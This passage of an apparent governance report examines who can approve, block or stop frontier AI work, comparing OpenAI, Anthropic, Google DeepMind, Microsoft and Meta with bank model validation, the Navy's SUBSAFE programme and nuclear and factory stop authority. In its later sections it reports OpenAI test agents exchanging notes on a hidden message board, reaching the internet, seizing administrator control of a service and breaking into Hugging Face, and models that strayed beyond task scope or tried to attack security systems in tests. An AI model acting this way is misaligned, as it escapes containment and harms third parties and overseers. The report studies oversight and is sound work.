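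Company staff may prepare the committee's papers, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that it works alone. But that arrangement would leave it dependent on the people it oversees. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee's formal authority has grown since 2024, but its real authority depends on whether it can learn what management hasn't told it. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether anyone had told the committee about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the company's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

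### Two frameworks and a promised third

In May 2026, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the California law, a developer that fails to follow the framework it published to comply with the law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Departing from the Preparedness Framework alone would mainly damage OpenAI's reputation.

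The campaign Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework has no such rule and applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released outside the company. The campaign also contrasts the older framework's commitment to outside testing with the newer one's statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. This contrast is weaker than it appears, because even under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses outside evaluators only if it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available.

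The newer framework is broader in some respects. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had moved out of the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

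The newer framework leaves the release procedure much as it was. It refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides on launches. It also makes one OpenAI company legally responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, for compliance with the European code. The legal department oversees changes to the newer framework, and the Safety and Security Committee sees material updates "for oversight". OpenAI doesn't say whether the committee could reject an update.

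By September 2026, the Preparedness Framework was 17 months old. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but it still described the company as it was before the restructuring and left out the committee's newer powers. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the document. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. The revision could change the balance of authority if it lets someone outside the training team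 reject a safety case, because reviewers could then object before the company had spent most of the money.

### How the procedure handled Astra

The first model to reach the Critical threshold tested these arrangements. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure computing environments.

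OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, together with a *Safety overview* of the model's protections.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that point, but it didn't. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them. OpenAI could answer that the requirements it set in August were the missing standard, and that work that failed to meet them did stop. Either way, the people who judged the safeguards had no published standard to measure them against.

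Astra performed much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in safety tests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. In simulated tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. But roughly one in twelve of the trick requests still got past Astra's own refusals, so safety also depended on monitoring and on restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. Testing alone can't determine whether that combination is good enough, so someone had to make that judgement and accept the remaining risk.

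Neither announcement identifies that person. OpenAI writes "we believe" and "we have determined", and doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Under the framework, the group should have assessed the safeguards and leadership should have made the decision, but the public can't tell what the group recommended or who allowed the large training run to restart.

Later that month, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. This is good evidence that OpenAI's procedure can end in a refusal, but it isn't evidence that the reviewers could have forced one if leadership had wanted to launch.

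### The procedures at four other developers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives one safety official a formal part in release decisions. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, internal teams wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed. The Officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, which is more authority than OpenAI's advisory group has. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to an insider, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer.

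Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, the two had to share their decision and the evidence with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The policy gave neither body a vote on the release. The Trust has a slower influence through its power to elect a majority of the board. The board also approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. This makes the decision-makers more important, because reviewers who can no longer point to a binding rule have to persuade them instead.

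Google DeepMind relies on committees to approve releases. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set thresholds called critical capability levels. A model that reached one could go on general release only after a corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, had found the safety case adequate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Because such a committee's approval is required, it has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Its independence depends on who sits on it, and in 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council.

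At Microsoft and Meta, executives decide whether to release a model. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, staff submit the test results with a recommendation for deployment, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, approve or reject it. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields as needed. A leadership team may then ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release.

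| Developer | Who gathers evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Block on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and restructuring conditions) | Internal evaluators, sometimes outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Leadership, the Safety and Security Committee and the board | Two formal requests for delay by the committee |
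| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Internal safety teams | The same teams, through their reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two deciders | The company delayed pretraining in November 2026; no refusal by the Officer is publicly known |
| Google DeepMind (2025 frameworks) | Internal evaluators | Teams that prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body | None publicly known |
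| Microsoft (February 2025 framework) | Internal and other qualified evaluators | Staff who prepare the deployment case | Executive officers or their delegates | The same officers | None publicly known |
| Meta (February 2025 framework) | Research and product teams | The same teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | The same leadership team | None publicly known |

The last column is a poor guide to how cautious each company is. The record shows no block if a reviewer persuades a team to fix a model before the final meeting, or if everyone ignores the reviewer. Companies also have little reason to publish their internal disagreements. The OpenAI entry exists only because a lawsuit led the committee's chair to testify in court.

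### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training and comes well before any decision on release. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

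Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision, so it looks like management's choice rather than a case of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust stopping something management wanted to do. Only a few months earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If an executive can delay on their own initiative, they can usually also resume without a reviewer's consent.

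The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### Whether executives should have the last word

One argument for leaving the decision to executives is that their responsibilities are broader than a technical reviewer's. A release affects customers, security, staff, legal exposure and the money available for later safety work, and a reviewer sees only part of this. Delaying a release can also do harm. Astra's ability to find security flaws helps the people who repair them, for example, and they lose that help while it is held back. If a release goes wrong, regulators and courts will want to hold someone responsible who had the authority to prevent it, and a chief executive who had to follow a reviewer's verdict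 could blame the reviewer.

The same executives are under the most commercial pressure. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed over slowing down in August 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but leadership decides whether OpenAI has met them.

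Incentives can distort release decisions even when everyone acts in good faith, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that launching a month early is worth $500 million to a developer and carries a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the launch is a bad idea. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $100 million and the launch looks profitable. If the chance were only 0.01 per cent, the expected damage would be $20 million and the launch would be worth making, but a reviewer who would be blamed for a disaster and get no credit for a success might still refuse. The developer and the reviewer are both biased in Crawford and Sobel's sense, but in opposite directions.

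AI developers sometimes resist commercial pressure. In 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run while preparing its share offering, and then withheld a finished model. But it held back the training run soon after a serious security incident, under heavy public scrutiny, when carrying on as normal would also have harmed the company. Neither case shows what executives would do if a reviewer objected to a profitable launch and nobody outside the company was watching.

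The argument from responsibility shows that a launch should need an executive's approval, but not that this approval should be enough. Anthropic's 2025 policy required two people to agree, and the chief executive still answered for the outcome. Under the conditions of OpenAI's restructuring, directors must instead ignore shareholders' returns when they decide on safety. That is hard for directors who consider those returns during the rest of the same meeting, so the number of directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board matters.

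If a launch needs two approvals, an overcautious reviewer can block a worthwhile one, as in the example with the 0.01 per cent risk. A right of appeal would limit this problem. The reviewer could stop a launch for a fixed period, and a board committee with its own staff would then settle the disagreement. OpenAI already has most of what this requires. Its framework lets the committee review leadership's decisions, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the committee when leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If OpenAI made that notice automatic and held the launch until the committee replied, executives would still make the decision whenever the reviewers agreed with them.

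## Reviewers whose approval is required in banks, submarines and company AI committees

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise against a launch but cannot prevent one. Banks and the US Navy give some technical reviewers more power. A bank is supposed to keep a statistical model out of use if an independent check finds serious faults, and a submarine can't begin sea trials while engineers outside the programme that builds it object. Some companies that use AI have set up committees with similar power.

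### How a bank validates a model

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes how banks should check their models. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The table sets out the steps, with an invented example of a model for small-business loans.

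| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers state the model's purpose, document its design and data, and test it, including on extreme inputs | A team builds a model that predicts defaults |
| Independent validation | People with no stake in the result examine the design and data and run further tests | Validators notice that nearly all the data come from years of growth |
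| Findings | Validators challenge the developers and escalate what they find | They report that the model may understate defaults in a recession |
| Conditions or refusal | The bank forbids or tightly limits use until the developers correct significant faults, and rejects a model they cannot correct | The bank allows the model only for loans below $100,000 |
| Use | Staff compare predictions with results and record each override | Loan officers overrule the model in 15 per cent of cases |
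| Periodic review | At least once a year, the bank checks whether the model still works and whether the validation was sufficient | Validators test the model again after interest rates rise |

Much of the work after launch is back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period that the developers did not use to build it. Suppose the model predicts a 2 per cent default rate on 10,000 loans, or 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would usually fall between about 172 and 228, and 260 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the true range is much wider. The validators have to judge whether the model is faulty or the year was unusually bad, and the regulators warned that back-testing would not always give a clear answer.

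The regulators also considered it a sign that the model needs revision if loan officers often overrule it, or if their decisions consistently turn out better than its predictions.

### Effective challenge

The regulators called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They named three conditions for it.

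- Incentives: the reviewers have reason to look for faults. It helps if they are separate from the developers and if their pay depends on the quality of their reviews.
- Competence: the reviewers have the technical skill to criticise the model, and they know the business that uses it.
- Influence: the reviewers can make sure that somebody acts on what they find. This comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

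An approval right gives a reviewer explicit authority, which is only one part of influence. A committee of senior executives may be able to block any model in the bank but not understand the test results. A skilled analyst whose bonus depends on how much the bank lends can understand the results, but has a reason to be satisfied with them.

The people who use a model can also challenge it, and they often know things that the validators don't. But the Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned banks against relying on users, because they rarely object to errors that benefit them. A lending manager will complain about a model that turns away good customers, but may be slow to notice one that underestimates risk and lets the branch meet its targets. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the manager is an adviser whose bias has a predictable direction.

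The regulators also suggested judging whether validators have influence by looking for cases in which their work changed a model or its use. This is a better test than an organisation chart, although it misses faults that developers fix because they know a validator is coming. The regulators drew on supervisory and industry experience, and did not compare losses at banks with strong and weak validation. Effective challenge is therefore a well-considered standard, but SR 11-7 does not show how much loss it prevents.

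### The guidance in force in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and reviewers still need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change, but much of the rest is less strict. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they no longer give a minimum frequency for reviews. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

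The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces material such as text or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. Regulators excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models that score loan applications. Each bank has to use its own risk management practices to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, objected that this left bankers to sort out for themselves many of the concerns about AI agents.

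There is a case for the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which banks can back-test because they can turn out to be right or wrong. A system's answers to customers' letters are harder to score. But the exclusion leaves the newest systems, which banks understand least, with the weakest official support for independent validation. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC said that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

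By June 2026, regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations without waiting for new rules, as PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI.

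The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general, though the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may expect stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a basic rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

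The framework creates no requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework suggests that a bank keep a complete inventory of its AI systems, name an accountable executive, and give someone the authority to approve a system at important points in its life cycle. It also allows a bank to vary how independent its checks are according to how the system is used. A US bank may therefore require a validator's consent before it launches an AI agent, but neither the April guidance nor the November framework obliges it to.

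### SUBSAFE and the separation of technical authority

The US Navy went further than the bank regulators after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those tested were below standard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room, although nobody knows the exact cause.

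The shipyard had evidence of a serious problem before the submarine sailed, but the inspection had to fit the schedule. Less than two months after the loss, the Navy created its SUBSAFE submarine safety programme, which divides authority among three organisationally independent parts of the Naval Sea Systems Command.

The technical authority consists of engineers with formal warrants for particular subjects. They set the technical standards, and only they can approve departures. The programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and performance, but can choose only among options the engineers accept. A safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits the shipyards, contractors and naval offices that do the work.

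Before sea trials, the manager presents a package of evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Each of them can stop the certification until a problem is resolved. The official must confirm that they all agree and discuss any dissent. After the trials, a second review takes place before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

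The evidence has to come from records that workers make and sign as they do the job, such as weld forms and pressure test results. The Navy will not certify work without these records, however good the work is. This makes it easier for reviewers to refuse approval, because when a form is missing they don't have to prove that a weld is dangerous.

SUBSAFE reviewers also know what they are certifying, because the programme covers only whether the submarine keeps water out and can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. An AI reviewer who has to decide whether a system is "responsible" has a much vaguer job, and a project team can more easily dispute the decision.

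The MIT Energy Initiative, in *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, calls SUBSAFE "wildly successful". Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes that the programme would not have prevented.

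A drop from 13 expected losses to one is far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. The early figure averages the primitive boats of 1915 with the nuclear submarines of 1963, and it isn't adjusted for how many submarines were at sea. Designs, training and rescue from flooding all changed in the same period. The Navy also introduced design rules, better records, audits and the separation of powers at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of giving engineers a veto. The record is good evidence that a fleet can operate for decades under a strict approval system, but weaker evidence that the veto kept the fleet safe.

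### AI committees in companies that use AI

Reviewers at a company that buys or adapts AI may see dozens of unrelated proposals, with no danger as clear as a submarine sinking to focus their attention. The company can organise the reviews in three main ways.

A central committee reviews every project in the company, so it applies the same standard throughout and can notice that four departments are about to buy the same faulty product. However, it knows less about each department's work than the people who make the proposals. When each department has its own committee, the reviewers understand the work, but they work alongside the people whose plans they judge, and standards can diverge between departments.

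In a mixed arrangement, local reviewers clear the simple cases and send the rest to a central committee. Much depends on who decides which cases are simple. If a project team can label its own chatbot low-risk, the team has most of the real authority, regardless of the committee's charter. The OCC's approach would help because it sorts systems by the consequences of failure and by how much they can do on their own, so a team can't escape review by describing its technology as basic.

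A committee can block a project only if the company withholds something the project needs, such as money, access to data or a connection to live systems, until the committee agrees. The governance group in the American College of Radiology's guideline has this power over new tools. An ethics board whose opinion the project team may ignore is only advisory. Generative AI makes any committee easier to bypass, because an employee can start using a chatbot without a budget or a project. This is a practical reason to keep the inventory that the OCC suggests.

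Reliable figures on how often company committees refuse AI projects are hard to find, and a refusal rate alone would be difficult to interpret. A committee that refused 2 of 100 proposals but made 30 teams change their plans would probably have more influence over what the company does than one that refused 20 of 100 because teams submitted them half-finished. A useful record would count refusals, the conditions a committee imposed, the projects that teams withdrew before a decision and the exceptions that executives granted.

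Another problem for committees is that teams shape their proposals to get them approved, as Dessein found happens when the less-informed side holds a veto. A committee can limit this by asking for signed records, as SUBSAFE does, instead of the team's own description of the risks.

### How approval rights fail, and what organisations have tried

Exceptions are the simplest way around a required approval. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank could use a model before validation if a proper check was not feasible, for example because there was too little data. The 2026 guidance gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to do so. This change is significant because the people who want a model can almost always call their need urgent. The Federal Reserve advises banks to make up for the missing validation by telling those affected about the model's limitations, restricting its use or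 monitoring it more closely. The guidance has no figures on how often banks do this or how well it works.

The Navy doesn't let programme managers waive standards, because they may be under pressure to meet a schedule. For each exception, the engineer who holds the warrant for that subject has to identify the risk and judge it acceptable, after discussing it with the manager and the safety office. *Technical Authority*, a paper on a major submarine programme, similarly describes separating the two roles as a way to shield engineering decisions from pressure from budgets and deadlines, though it also discusses the compromises that the two sides reach in practice.

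If reviewers first see a system when it is finished, the company has already spent the money and perhaps promised a launch date, so a refusal is far more expensive than it would have been at the start. The Navy deals with this by writing SUBSAFE requirements into the design and construction contracts and collecting evidence throughout the work. The 2026 bank guidance similarly includes effective challenge at every stage from development to monitoring. However, a reviewer who helped design a system may find it hard to reject it later. A second reviewer who joins only for the final decision would reduce that risk.

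Long queues can make a committee ineffective even when everyone respects it. Suppose a committee can review ten proposals a month, and proposals arrive at random and vary in difficulty. In the standard queueing model, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(10 − a) months, where a is the number that arrive each month. A team waits about two weeks on average when eight proposals arrive each month, a month when nine arrive, and two months at nine and a half. Near the committee's limit, a small increase in demand greatly lengthens the wait, and teams begin to look for ways to avoid the committee.

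Bank regulators have responded to such pressure mainly by requiring less review. Under SR 26-2, a bank may decide that a model is immaterial, and then only has to list it and watch for signs that it has become important. In the queueing example, sending half of the nine and a half proposals to local reviewers would cut the central committee's delay from two months to about six days, or somewhat longer if the harder cases stayed with the committee. Sorting then becomes a source of risk, because the committee never sees an important system that has been mislabelled.

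The Navy tried to add reviewers instead. From 1998, as its workforce aged and shrank, the Naval Sea Systems Command hired more than 1,000 engineers, but departures reduced the net gain to only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he was still worried about the command's ability to support and oversee submarine programmes. Reviewers take a long time to gain experience, so a company that expects many more AI proposals next year has to start hiring well before a backlog forms.

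A committee that meets early and takes its time can still learn nothing if all its evidence comes from the developers. The 2011 guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. Validators may also compare a model with a rival one and investigate where the two disagree. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that close agreement could give false comfort, and the bleed detector supports this warning because it shared many of its errors with all five checking models.

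This dependence is worst with products from outside vendors, who may refuse to disclose their code or training data. SR 26-2 tells banks to keep comparing such a model's output with real results, which they can do without seeing inside it. This method is sound for credit scores because borrowers eventually repay or default. It is harder to use on a generative system that the vendor keeps updating, because the version the bank tested in March may be gone by June.

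Approvals can become routine after years without a disaster. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in 1985 it set up the safety and quality office as an independent body. The office's audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed. A group of senior experts then reviewed the programme, which became more urgent after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. They found that past success had made people complacent, and that people had come to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

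The Navy had lost no certified submarines during this time, so it discovered that the approval system was weakening only because it sent people to look. It now audits its own headquarters as well as the shipyards. In annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, to remind them what the paperwork is meant to prevent. The Navy lost no certified submarines until at least 2003, but it had lost none before the reforms either, so the record can't show whether they worked.

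A company could test its AI committee more directly than by looking at the committee's accident record. It could occasionally submit a proposal with a known fault, such as test data that the developers had already used for training, and see whether the committee finds the fault.

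## Operators and the authority to stop a running system

A committee can take weeks to review a proposal, because nothing is running yet. Once a system is running, operators such as on-call engineers are often the first to notice a fault, and they may have to decide whether to halt the system before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI's staff faced that decision several times in the summer of 2026, when AI agents they were testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

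### The decisions around the Hugging Face breach

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging notes. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or whether anybody proposed a halt.

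Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives with a broader warning that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* account of the emails. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees could only advise, and they said OpenAI added no security measures.

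On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents in the test were using the message board and reaching into other parts of the network. The responders knew far more than the team in May appears to have known, and they had identified a specific test to switch off. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping it "was not required".

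OpenAI has not published its employees' reasoning, an omission Mowshowitz (2026) criticised in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. The responders may have been looking for an intruder and, once they had traced the scanning to a hacking test, taken it to be part of that test. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that even after the breach, it at first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as a problem with how its models behaved. The word "advised" also leaves it unclear whether the on-call staff could have halted the test themselves or could only recommend a halt.

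Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service that hosted the message board. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restored a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or see why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and doesn't say who approved this. Agents reached the internet again within about a day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

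Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not link the attack to their own agents until 20 July, after a new alert the day before. They stopped the ExploitGym tests and began wider containment. By 23 July they had reported shutting down everything that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. They later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

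Not For Private Gain considers the breach foreseeable and avoidable, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The advice of 27 June probably looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time, since on-call staff deal with many alerts that come to nothing. The restart is harder to defend, because by 7 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service, and a longer pause would mainly have delayed testing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, count about two months between the first visible signs and an understanding of what they meant, and argue that developers should record such delays.

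### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reviewed the incident with oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee, Fortune (2026) reported in July. In August, OpenAI published a new procedure in which automated monitors examine the models' actions and written reasoning. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the responders needed a reason to stop. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations involving tools whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

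OpenAI believes that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But its responders had received an alert two weeks before the breach and decided not to stop. An earlier page would have made a difference mainly because it now comes with the pause rule. The monitors can also miss things. Fortune (2026) noted in August that research, including work by scientists at Anthropic, had shown that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals.

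In November, OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research workloads, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if the system itself goes down. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, links the launch to an alert that had not led to the expected stop. The new system removes only a small part of the delay, because at OpenAI's target speeds, monitors and staff may take an hour to raise and assess an alert, about a hundred times as long as the halt.

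OpenAI has taken people out of some of these decisions. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI was also developing a way to end evaluations when paged staff don't respond. Automatic stops suit events that are easy to detect and never acceptable. The activity on 27 June was harder to classify because the test was supposed to involve hacking.

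OpenAI warns developers that setting up an alert does not turn on automatic stopping. Companies that build products on its models therefore have to make sure someone will read and act on alerts, even at night, or write software that responds to them.

### The engineer beside the nuclear shift supervisor

The operators at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, had the authority to stop the leak throughout the 1979 accident, but they misunderstood what their reactor was doing, so a faster switch would not have helped them. On 28 March, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators concluded from their instruments that it held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half the core melted. An operator later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing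 the backup valve, which ended the leak.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring plants to have a Shift Technical Advisor on duty from 1980. The adviser needed a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. In an emergency, the adviser was to stand back from the controls, work out what was happening and advise the shift supervisor, who remained in command. The rest of the time, the adviser studied operating experience for lessons about safety. Advisers could work outside the control room if they could reach it within ten minutes.

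A supervisor could ignore this advice, and an engineer who spent most of the shift elsewhere might be slow to contradict operators with decades of experience. In a 1985 policy statement, the NRC allowed plants to combine the adviser's job with that of a senior reactor operator, who holds an operating licence and can direct the crew. The NRC preferred this arrangement, but plants could keep a separate adviser, who was then supposed to take an active part in the shift, for example by reading the logs and attending handovers.

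The combined post gives engineering knowledge to someone who can act on it, so less of it is lost than when it has to be given as advice. But a senior operator who has been making decisions all shift may share the rest of the crew's mistaken idea of what is happening. In an emergency, that person may also be too busy directing the response to step back and assess it.

The best evidence for a separate adviser is indirect. Woods (1984), in *Some Results on Operator Performance in Emergency Events*, analysed 99 simulated emergencies with 23 experienced nuclear crews. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions, but they caught none of their mistakes about the state of the plant until someone from outside the crew intervened. This supports bringing in a person who doesn't share the crew's assumptions, but it doesn't show that a Shift Technical Advisor would succeed in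 that role. Direct comparisons of separate and combined posts are scarce. The combined post probably helps most when a crew lacks engineering knowledge, and the separate one when a knowledgeable crew has misread the situation.

OpenAI's responders in June arguably had the second problem, since they had found the message board but did not treat it as a reason to stop. Besides the security team, OpenAI now pages safety and research staff, who are more likely to ask why the agents are talking to each other. These staff still need to look at the evidence themselves, because if the security team has already labelled the activity a normal test, they may accept that label.

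### Cords and stop-work authority

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to report a problem, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish them for it. A team leader then comes to help, and the line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the workstation. If they haven't solved the problem by then, that section of the line stops. In a Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Mishina (1992) reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

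Most pulls cause little disruption, so workers can ask for help before they are sure that something is wrong. They also get regular practice. OpenAI's pause rule works the same way, in that the activity stops if nobody settles the question in time. The limit is 30 minutes at OpenAI and the time a car spends at a workstation at Toyota. Toyota's problems are easier to judge, though. A team leader can usually see within seconds whether a part fits, while an engineer may need hours to understand why an AI agent behaved as it did.

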